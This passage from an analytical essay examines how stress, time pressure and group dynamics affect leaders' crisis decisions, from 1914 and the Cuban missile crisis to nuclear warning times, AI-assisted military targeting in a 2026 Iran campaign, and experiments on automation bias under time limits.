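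A single crisis, chosen because it ended in a world war, cannot show how often leaders behave this way. Holsti accepted that a social scientist might reject the hypotheses if only one crisis in ten resembled 1914, but he added that even this rate would be no reason for complacency, given twentieth-century weapons.

### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Brecher tested 23 hypotheses from studies of 1914, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis against Israel's experience before and during the wars of 1967 and 1973. The Israeli cases supported more than two-thirds of them. Brecher suggested that crises may be alike in how leaders process information, whom they consult, which bodies make the decisions, and how they consider alternatives.

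Brecher named the consideration of alternatives as an area in which leaders may behave alike from one crisis to the next, but this does not show that Israeli leaders considered fewer alternatives as stress rose. They could have behaved alike by considering fewer options, by comparing them more carefully, or by changing their approach as the danger grew and receded. The two Israeli crises also involved some of the same people, including Moshe Dayan, who was defence minister in both wars, so a pattern that appears in both is weaker evidence than one found in two unrelated countries.

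The 1973 crisis fits poorly with threat rigidity, because Israel did not fall back on its most practised response. It had struck first in 1956 and 1967, and pre-emption had become part of its military doctrine. McKenzie-Smith (1976), in *Crisis Decisions Making in Israel*, notes that in October 1973 the government decided not to strike first. The government also did not order its large reserve forces to mobilise until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Stress may have had little to do with the delay, since leaders who do not expect an attack have less reason to feel stressed.

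### Crises in which leaders decided well

The International Crisis Behavior Project provides the most detailed evidence that crises need not ruin decisions. Its first four volumes of case studies covered Israel in 1967 and 1973, the United States during the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Middle East crises of 1958, 1970 and 1973, and the Soviet Union during the Prague Spring of 1968. George concluded from them that, in important respects, decision-making often improved in a crisis or remained good or acceptable.

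One reason may be that performance peaks at moderate stress, as the inverted-U hypothesis holds, and stress in these cases was moderate. But the researchers had no direct measure of how much stress each leader felt, so they could not rule out that some leaders coped well with acute stress.

Judgements of quality also vary. In a separate study of the Israeli decisions that led to war in 1967, Janice Stein and Raymond Tanter found the quality "rather mixed", in George's words. Good procedure should improve the odds of a good decision, but it doesn't guarantee one. A government can consult widely, weigh its options and still do something most outsiders think is wrong, as many thought when Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

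Several of these crises also left leaders time to think. The Berlin blockade lasted almost a year. In the Cuban missile crisis, which the four volumes did not cover, the threat was extreme but leaders had days to decide. American intelligence specialists estimated that the Soviet missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*. President Kennedy decided early on to use all the time available and not let anyone hurry him. Most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, but after several days of discussion he chose a naval blockade. With a ten-hour deadline, he might have chosen differently even if nobody had been more frightened.

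### Scoring the complexity of leaders' words

Integrative complexity is a score for how many perspectives a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. Coders usually score passages from 1 to 7. Suppose a leader is writing about a hostile neighbour:

| Passage | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| "They understand only force." | 1 |
| "Firmness may deter them, but it may also frighten them into attacking." | 3 |
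| "Firmness may deter or frighten them, so we should pair a deadline with a private assurance that makes it safe for them to give way." | 5 |

The score measures the structure of the thinking and not whether it is correct. Someone could give a complex defence of a foolish policy.

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war (1914 and 1950) and three ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

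The contrast between 1914 and 1962 is suggestive, but five crises is a very small sample. Even if both war crises had scored lower than all three peaceful ones, that ordering would occur by chance one time in ten. The result can be statistically significant only if each message within a crisis counts as independent evidence, and messages from the same few leaders in the same few weeks are not really independent.

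Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, looked more closely at one of the peaceful crises. Overall, members of the Kennedy administration maintained moderate complexity in their thinking through even the most dangerous moments. The changes that did occur fitted the theories that people put more effort into complex thinking when a problem deserves it and that stress eventually wears down their capacity for it. Complexity did not differ significantly between "hawks", who favoured force, and "doves", who opposed it.

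Guttieri and colleagues also found that private remarks were significantly more complex than public ones. Leaders simplify for the public, so a researcher who compares private telegrams from one crisis with speeches from another may mistake a difference in audience for a difference in thinking.

### A much larger collection of speeches

The political scientist Bradford Morrison has applied the same idea to far more crises. His 2023 slides, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, describe 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian heads of government. A computer program scored the paragraphs to approximate hand coding. There was enough text for 142 of the 175 crises since 1918 involving at least one of these countries.

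| Relationship tested | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's complexity and the start of a crisis two months later | −1.07 | 0.010 |
| Violent trigger and complexity during the crisis | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Threat to national existence or of grave damage, and complexity during the crisis | +0.11 | 0.01 |
| Complexity during the crisis and severity of the country's response | −0.81 | 0.04 |

The coefficients are on different scales, so their sizes cannot be compared. If the first comes from a logistic model, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, a leader who scored 0.2 points lower than usual would have had about 24 per cent higher odds of a crisis two months later. Average scores in the crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58, so 0.2 points is a sizeable change.

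The third row shows that leaders facing the gravest threats spoke in slightly more complex terms than leaders facing lesser threats. This fits poorly with the view that stress simplifies thinking, because the gravest threats should cause the most stress. The model adjusted for how complex each leader's language usually was, so the difference was not just due to which leaders faced grave threats. Perhaps leaders make more effort when survival is at stake. Their language was slightly simpler in crises with a violent trigger, such as an attack.

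Individual cases also show that complex language does not guarantee success. Britain scored highest when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936, and it also scored high during the Munich crisis of 1938. Historians have widely criticised its response to both. The United States scored lowest in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, which led to a much deeper American involvement in Vietnam.

A later dissertation, Morrison's *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), compared two explanations of how complexity might affect war. Leaders who think in complex terms may be better at finding arrangements that both sides can accept. Alternatively, leaders who think in simple terms may seem more resolute, so opponents are less likely to challenge them. Lower complexity went with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths,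 which favours the first explanation. Complexity was not significantly related to whether a country started the violence or succeeded in the crisis.

### Why simple language before a war may not be due to stress

A leader who has already decided to fight has no reason to keep discussing the other side's point of view. Simple language before a war may therefore result from that decision, or from an attempt to rally the public. Some leaders also speak simply all the time.

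An outside event can make leaders more likely both to use simple language and to respond with force. Suppose half of 200 crises begin with an armed attack. After an attack, 80 per cent of leaders use simple language and 60 per cent respond with force. Without one, 20 per cent use simple language and 10 per cent respond with force. Suppose also that, within each group, leaders who use simple language are no more likely to respond with force than those who don't. Across all 200 crises, simple language would still be associated with force, because both are more common after an attack.

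| | Simple language | Complex language |
|---|---|---|
| Violent responses after an attack | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Violent responses without an attack | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All violent responses | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that simple thinking more than doubles the risk of violence. The real data may be misleading in a similar way. In *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, the link between low complexity and a more severe response was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for the gravity of the threat and whether the crisis had begun violently.

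None of these studies measured stress separately from language. To show that stress caused a war, a researcher would have to show that the leaders were more stressed than usual, that stress made their thinking less complex, and that they would have avoided war if their thinking had stayed as complex as usual. The available research partly addresses the second and third points but barely addresses the first. Using complexity as the measure of stress would hide this problem, because every other cause of simple language would then count as stress.

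### Pressure to agree

Advisers can correct a stressed leader's mistakes or share them. George described two ways that small groups come to agree too easily. The more familiar is direct pressure on anyone who raises awkward questions. The other, which is harder to notice, is the closeness that can develop among members of a group under attack, like that of soldiers who depend on each other in combat. Members get reassurance and affection from the group and become less willing to upset it. Participants described President Johnson's circle of advisers on Vietnam in similar terms.

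Agreement is especially attractive when no facts can settle a question. Nobody could know for sure whether bombing North Vietnam would make it negotiate, so an unsure adviser might be reassured that five intelligent colleagues thought it would. But their agreement is weak evidence if each of them is relying on the others in the same way.

Leaders may increase the pressure themselves. The politician Adlai Stevenson observed that Johnson was very uncomfortable when no adviser fully approved of a decision he had just made. *The Psychophysiological Effects of Stress* (2009), a study for the US Defense Department, suggests that stressed leaders may punish dissent and surround themselves with people who already agree with them. It attributes this to brain chemicals such as dopamine and oxytocin, but the behaviour can be explained without them, since most people find support pleasant under strain.

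### How organisations cope

Crises tend to move decisions to a few people at the top, as threat rigidity predicts, and this can be an advantage. George noted that serious outside pressure often weakens the rivalries and routines that distort information in a large bureaucracy. He also noted that organisations under stress often search more widely for information if they have time. Frequent or constant crises can have the opposite effect.

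When routines weaken, leaders can also escape a check on their decisions. On 1 August 1914, Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the British navy, asked the Cabinet for permission to call out the naval reserves. The Cabinet refused, but he gave the order anyway.

A small group may also receive more messages than it can read. Suppose officials can study 100 telegrams a day and 300 arrive each day. If they read in order, by the end of the third day they will have read only the first day's telegrams, and 600 will be unread. If they skip ahead, they have to decide which telegrams matter before reading them. Shapiro and Gilbert concluded that in a crisis people screen out information and fail to connect new reports with earlier decisions. Communication increased enormously in 1914, but Holsti did not settle how many messages amount to an overload.

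Shapiro and Gilbert also concluded that established groups manage crises better than groups formed for the occasion. They considered a conclusion well supported if at least two sound studies backed it and it either came from real decisions or seemed likely to apply to them, which is not a demanding standard. Kennedy assembled his advisers hurriedly during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, yet most observers think they did very good work.

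Contingency plans save time, but a real crisis usually differs from the one the planners imagined. According to George, the danger of applying a plan unchanged grows when crises are frequent, when there is little time to adapt the plan, and when secrecy has kept other departments from examining it.

The mobilisation plans of 1914 are the best-known example of earlier planning limiting leaders' options in a crisis. Russia's generals resisted mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that an army of a million men "cannot be improvised". The planners had removed the alternatives years earlier, when they were presumably calm, and Moltke may have been right that it was too late to create new ones, so these cases can be explained without assuming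 that stress played a part.

### When a leader breaks down

In George's view, few political leaders break down under the strain of making decisions, but some do. A senior official in the Kennedy administration told George in 1984 that two important members of the president's advisory group had been unable to cope during the missile crisis. They became passive and stopped carrying out their responsibilities. Their colleagues noticed and took over their duties.

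Theodore Sorensen, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that fatigue could "numb the good sense as well as the senses" of normally articulate men. Guttieri and colleagues found moderate complexity overall, and their results do not clearly show what Sorensen and the official described. An average across many speakers can stay steady while one or two fall silent, because people who say nothing produce no text to score.

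Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli army's chief of staff, temporarily gave up his duties in the weeks before the 1967 war. He was either visibly overstressed or suffering from nicotine poisoning, so even in this well-known case, stress may not have been the cause.

In several of George's other examples, the leader's stress reaction came after a disaster, so it cannot explain the disaster. Stalin apparently suffered a temporary depression after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, came close to collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. India's Jawaharlal Nehru was incapacitated after a military defeat in 1962, as was Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1967. A country may still need sound decisions after a defeat to arrange a ceasefire or prepare for another attack.

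People also respond very differently to the same events. *Personal Functioning under Stress* (2008), by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, compared five Israeli leaders on the second day of the 1973 war. Dayan and the general commanding the southern front performed very poorly. The prime minister, Golda Meir, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, performed very well, and the northern commander did adequately. Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute the differences to how accountable each leader felt and how much support each had. With only five leaders, it is difficult to separate these influences from personality or from their different jobs, but the comparison shows why one person's breakdown need not cripple a government.

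Others can step in only if they notice the problem and have the authority and time to act. Kennedy's advisers could cover for two colleagues because the group shared its work, and Israel could spare Rabin briefly in a crisis that lasted three weeks. Standing in for a head of government is much harder, and harder still in a dictatorship. George warned that stress can also damage judgement without any outward sign, in which case colleagues may have no reason to intervene. If a leader had only minutes to respond to an attack, colleagues might not discover the problem until the order had gone out.

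## How faster weapons and AI systems shrink the time to decide

In 1962, Kennedy had about ten days before the missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire. A president who learns that missiles are already in flight has minutes. A subtraction gives the number:

time to decide = warning time − (detection + assessment + communication + execution)

Warning time runs from the launch of an attack until it arrives. In that time, sensors must detect the launch, and officers must assess whether it is real and where it is heading, then reach the leader and explain the options. Once the leader has chosen, the forces need time to carry out the order.

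### A thirty-minute warning

Long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Satellites would detect the launch first. Radars would pick up the missiles some minutes later, so officers could check the two kinds of sensor against each other, according to a Cold War report for the U.S. Senate. The President would then join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers, hear the options, and probably choose from a book of prepared plans, giving an order that nobody could reverse.

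A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that land-based Minuteman missiles would take about seven minutes to reach high altitude after the President's decision. That leaves about 23 of the 30 minutes for everything else. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the President would have less than ten of those minutes to decide, which would leave more than 13 for detection, assessment and communication.

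The table uses these figures and assumes that the steps before the decision take 13 minutes in both kinds of attack.

| Minutes | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine closer to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection, assessment and communication | −13 | −13 |
| Execution | −7 | −7 |
| Time to decide | 10 | −5 |

Halving the warning time cuts the time to decide by far more than half, because the other steps take as long as before. Losing even five minutes of warning, a sixth of the total, would cut the President's time from ten minutes to five. The submarine column may be too pessimistic, since coastal radars would detect those missiles relatively early. If the steps before the decision took six minutes instead of 13, the President would have two minutes to decide.

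Other estimates are lower, even for an attack from Russia. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis gives the President two to three minutes at best to decide. If executing the order takes seven minutes, his estimate implies that the steps before the decision take about 20. No real attack has tested either estimate.

Unlike faster missiles, faster analysis leaves more time to decide. If computers cut five minutes from assessment, the President would have 15 minutes instead of ten. Computers can save time without losing accuracy by reading the same sensors faster, but acting on the satellites without waiting for the radars removes a check. In the earlier example of six indicators, leaving out just the second radar would have raised the official's estimate of the probability of an attack from 2 to 20 per cent.

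The time available also depends on what the President wants to do. The 30-minute limit applies to launching before the attack lands. Submarines at sea might survive the attack and bombers could leave their bases early, so the President could choose to wait. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, that a president can always keep gathering information, though in some circumstances waiting would leave the country worse off.

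Some analysts want the United States to give up the option of prompt launch because it received several false warnings during the Cold War. Others reply that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack, and that the option helps deter a real one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) says the command system is meant to let the President make decisions that are both informed and executable. These aims conflict when time is short. Waiting brings better information, but the Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that if the President dies before acting, getting a usable order from a successor will be very hard.

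### Three clocks

A nuclear warning is unusual because the military response and the gravest political choice a leader can make share one deadline. Most conflicts unfold on at least three different timescales.

The engagement clock covers a single shot or exchange. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. The campaign clock covers a series of operations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that American planners need 72 hours to prepare a day's air sorties. The political clock covers decisions to escalate, such as whether to bomb another country's territory for the first time. These decisions can take hours or weeks.

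Weapons that fire faster do not necessarily force political leaders to decide faster. Since the 1980s, the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically once operators switch on that mode. A successful interception can even give leaders more time, because a government that has not lost a ship has less reason to retaliate immediately.

Suppose the defences of two rival fleets start firing at each other's drones, and five minutes later a destroyer is sinking. The president can still take a week to respond, unless something about the fighting forces her to decide sooner. Chambers and colleagues list three reasons for using nuclear weapons promptly, and similar reasons apply to conventional forces. The president may want to strike back quickly to deter further attacks, to destroy enemy weapons before they are used, or to use her own before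 she loses them. If her admirals tell her that the rest of the fleet could be gone within the hour, she has only that hour to decide whether to use it.

Standing orders can also tie the time available for political decisions to the pace of combat. If the fleet already has permission to attack coastal missile batteries after losing a ship, whoever signed the order in effect made the political decision to strike the other country's territory. As with the mobilisation plans of 1914, they may have done so years earlier, in calm conditions but without knowledge of the current crisis.

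### Automating because the other side might

In machine-speed conflict, automated systems detect, choose or act faster than people can review each step. Strategists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that any military that insists on keeping a human in either role will lose.

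A government doesn't have to want machine-speed conflict to prepare for it. Suppose it values the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | Opponent keeps human review | Opponent automates |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps human review | 4 | 0 |
| Government automates | 3 | 2 |

The government's preferred outcome, worth 4, is for both sides to keep human review, since accidents are then least likely. Its worst outcome, worth 0, is to keep review while the opponent automates, because it would then be the slower side in a war. Automating is worth 3 if the opponent keeps review and 2 if the opponent also automates. If *p* is the chance that the opponent will automate, keeping review is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and automating is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Keeping review is better only if *p* is below one third. Two governments that both prefer human review may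 therefore both automate, if each thinks the chance that the other will is above one third. The first signs of automation on either side would then seem to confirm the other's fears.

In this version, reassurance such as inspections could solve the problem by lowering each side's estimate of *p*. If a government valued being the only one to automate at 5 instead of 3, it would automate regardless of what it expected its opponent to do, and reassurance would be useless. Whether reassurance can work therefore depends largely on how much of an advantage speed gives.

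According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the American military's Joint Warfighting Concept holds that the force that out-thinks its opponent and decides faster wins. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, which puts time pressure on choosing the systems as well as using them.

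Lacey's prediction is much stronger than this evidence supports. It depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task and remains aligned with its users' aims, and Lacey is most confident about the decisive early engagements of a war. The prediction is also about fighting, so a military that needs automated air defences to survive the first hour could still let a cabinet take its time choosing the war's aims.

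### Escalation before leaders can intervene

More alarmingly, two automated forces could turn a small clash into a large one before anyone in authority understands what has happened. Suppose each side's system answers every attack 30 seconds later with one that is 20 per cent larger, and leaders need ten minutes to find out and stop the exchange. By then there will have been 20 responses, and the latest attack will be about 38 times (1.2²⁰) the size of the first.

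If each response is 10 per cent smaller than the attack before it, the exchange shrinks to about an eighth of its original size by the time leaders intervene. If one system adds 20 per cent and the other subtracts 20 per cent, each pair of responses multiplies the violence by 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies down. Restraint on one side can therefore be enough to wind down the exchange, provided it outweighs the other side's aggression.

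The rules for responding determine whether a conflict escalates, and speed makes escalation harder to stop. With five minutes between attacks, the same aggressive rules would allow only two responses in ten minutes, and the latest attack would be 1.44 times as large as the first. Missiles take time to fly and ships run out of them, so an exchange every 30 seconds is easier to imagine between cyber tools or drones already within range than between navies far apart. Commanders also limit which weapons an automated system may use. The concern about rapid escalation would be most serious where designers had set such limits loosely, or where neither side knew the rules the other's systems followed.

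Critics raised this worry about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* describes a system the Defense Department was considering that would have let machines decide whether to launch land-based missiles, or at most given the President a yes-or-no choice. The magazine opposed the idea, citing frequent computer errors in the warning system. People had the chance to doubt the warning in the false alarms that did occur.

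The Trump administration said in February 2026 that a human would remain in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. That policy rules out a fully automatic launch, but it does not guarantee the human more than a few minutes to decide or an independent way to check the computers' output.

### AI targeting in Operation Epic Fury

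The largest recent test of military AI came in Operation Epic Fury, the conventional American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), or about 340 a day, roughly one every four minutes.

The Pentagon has confirmed that its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, helped plan and coordinate these strikes. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that it also identifies which unit is best placed to attack a target and drafts a plan. Officers used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the campaign,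 according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the system had done in Iran.

The role of particular AI models is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on a *Washington Post* article, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. DefenseScoop noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" but did not name them. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports sworn testimony from Stanley about a version of xAI's Grok. The government filed the testimony to help defend an xAI facility's power supply against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasise the model's importance.

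Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been almost impossible without AI. Retired general Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts to process it. Both are informed opinions, and they suggest that AI removed a bottleneck that had limited the pace of attacks.

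To judge how carefully people checked each target, an outsider would need to know how many reviewers there were and what they did, not just the number of strikes. If 250 officers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked ten hours, every target could receive two and a half hours of attention. With 25 officers, it would receive 15 minutes. Planners may also have studied some targets for years before the war.

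Critics of the campaign often cite the missile that hit a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day and killed over 170 people, most of them children. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command's preliminary assessment found that its intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, although the building had long been in civilian use. Klare writes that the site was also put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials said human error was a likelier cause than new technology.

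An out-of-date map could mislead a slow reviewer as easily as a fast one. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at recent images or ask when the map was last updated. The strike is therefore good evidence that the checks failed, but only weak evidence that speed was the cause.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene.

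The warning is plausible even when a person approves every strike, because that person could still have no time to question any of them. Lacey repeats a report that Israeli commanders using a system called Lavender early in the Gaza war had 20 seconds to decide whether to attack each target. Nobody has published comparable review times for Epic Fury. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Defense Department about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

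### How AI could give leaders more time

The way the available time is used also supports the case for military AI. Detection, assessment and communication take up at least 13 of the 30 minutes in a missile attack from Russia, and staff work takes up much of the time in slower crises. If software does this work faster and equally well, leaders have more time to think before the deadline. It might also keep less prominent indicators in view when a stressed official fixates on the prominent ones, although that depends on what it displays.

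Slow human planning doesn't guarantee good decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. They also report that an American army corps using Maven in 2022 needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

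*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base that compared human planners with an AI system. Each drafted courses of action for the same kind of operational problem, and assessors judged whether the plans could work given limits such as fuel.

| | Time taken | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Less than a minute | 97% |
| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% |

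A commander with half an hour to act would have about 11 minutes left after waiting for the human planners and 29 after waiting for the software. However, the vendor had cleaned and organised the data before the software received the problem. If somebody had to do that work during a crisis, the 29 minutes would shrink, perhaps to nothing. The trial lasted only two weeks, and the Air Force published the figures itself. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

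Independent tests have shown more modest gains. Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme, gives AI planning tools to the American commands for Europe and the Pacific. According to Newsroom America, an outside defence research organisation found that teams using such tools completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. At that rate, a ten-hour analysis would take about six and a half hours.

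The control groups make this more persuasive than the comparison at Nellis, and the gain is believable because it is much smaller. But the summary omits the organisation's name and the number of teams. The figure also appears in advertising for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, whose sponsor sells AI planning tools to the military. Evidence from ordinary office work is weaker still. The Defense Department claims large gains in efficiency, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that fewer than half of its employees use AI and that the quality of their output is unproven.

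### More thought or more operations

Faster analysis gives people more time to think only if they do not spend the saved time on something else. Suppose a targeting staff has a combined 60 working hours a day. Without AI, each target takes four hours to prepare and one hour to review, so the staff handles 12 targets a day. AI then cuts preparation to half an hour per target.

| Staff's choice | Targets a day | Preparation per target | Review per target |
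|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| AI, same number of targets | 12 | 30 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| AI, same review time | 40 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| AI, as many targets as the commander wants | 100 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |

The same software can give reviewers four and a half times as long or a tenth as long. It also makes human review look slower. Review took up a fifth of the time spent on each target before AI, but takes up two thirds with AI and an hour's review. A commander who wants to go faster will see the reviewers as the main delay, even though they work no more slowly than before. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a new system that would reduce preparation to almost nothing, leaving review as almost the only step to shorten.

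A third possibility is to employ fewer people. The army corps that replaced 2,000 staff with 20 may have made each decision faster, but it also lost many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

Military leaders' statements suggest that much of the saved time will go to operations. Cooper praised AI for helping commanders decide faster than the enemy can react. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a chance to shorten the 72-hour air planning cycle so that aircraft can respond sooner to new needs. Both aims are sensible in a war, since a target may move or the enemy may launch a missile while officers deliberate. But speeding up engagements and campaigns is a choice, and a government could also use faster staff work to give its cabinet an extra day to decide.

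The Nellis and Thunderforge results do not show what officers did with the time they saved. The war with Iran provides a little evidence on this. Maven helped the United States strike thousands of targets in quick succession, but Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war also showed a need for a better way to plan operations 90 days ahead.

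## How people use AI advice when time is short

An officer with six minutes to review a target that software has prepared can accept it, reject it or look for more evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect information that contradicts it. Many researchers expect time pressure to worsen this bias, because following advice is quicker than checking it.

Experiments only partly support this expectation. They measure three things that are easy to confuse: how often people consult an AI system, how often they follow its advice, and how well they tell its good advice from bad.

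Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are valid and 20 are mistakes, and two officers review them all.

| | Valid targets approved | Mistakes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Officer B | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80 |

Both officers follow the software 80 per cent of the time, so a count of approvals would show no difference between them. Officer A approves valid targets and mistakes at the same rate, which means the review does not distinguish one from the other. Officer B catches 18 of the 20 mistakes. Overreliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, so Officer A overrelies on the software far more than Officer B does.

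### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each time with a short explanation.

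In the second of three studies, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot. In the table, frequent users are the 315 participants who consulted the chatbot on at least two puzzles.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting | 80.3% | 67.4% |
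| Followed faulty advice after consulting | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when its advice was correct | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when its advice was faulty | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Time pressure did not make people consult the chatbot more, perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply took up much of the 30-second limit. It also did not make them follow faulty advice more often. Under the limit, people followed faulty advice slightly more often than correct advice, which suggests that they lost the slight ability they otherwise had to tell the two apart. But this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so it may be due to chance.

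The rates at which participants followed the chatbot's advice probably overstate its influence. Someone who has already thought of 10 cents needs no persuasion to agree with a chatbot that gives the same answer. More than half of the participants got the puzzle wrong when they had no chatbot.

### More errors without more reliance

Frequent users made more errors under the time limit, even though people followed faulty advice about as often as they did without the limit. This is possible because a person who rejects bad advice must still find the right answer unaided, which takes time.

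The next table illustrates this with rounded figures. They are approximate because the figures for how often people followed the chatbot's advice cover everyone who consulted it, while the accuracy figures cover only frequent users and include some puzzles they answered without consulting it.

| Out of 100 pieces of faulty advice | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, so the answer is wrong | 75 | 72 |
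| Rejected, and the person's own answer is right | 20 | 12 |
| Rejected, but the person's own answer is wrong or late | 5 | 16 |

Errors rise from 80 to 88, and the whole increase comes from people who rejected the advice. Similarly, an officer could see that a proposed target looks wrong but have no time to find out what the building is.

The same results suggest that relying more on AI can be sensible when time is short. Without a time limit, correct advice raised frequent users' accuracy 33 points above that of people without the chatbot, and faulty advice lowered it by 27 points. With a 30-second limit, correct advice added 39 points and faulty advice subtracted only 21, because hurried people got fewer answers right on their own. Consulting the chatbot therefore improved accuracy overall if its advice was right more than 44 per cent of the time without a limit, or more than 35 per cent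 of the time with the limit. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, although bombing a school is far worse than missing a valid target.

As with other experiments on time pressure, the results depend partly on which people the researchers counted. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as wrong, which kept slow participants in the data, but their accuracy figures don't separate people the chatbot misled from people who ran out of time. The results for frequent users are less reliable because people joined that group through their behaviour after the timer started, so the time limit may have changed who was in it.

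People may also not realize they should check the AI's advice. In the first study, which had no time limit, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### Whether the advice or the answer comes first

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each patient, but people could still answer after it reached zero.

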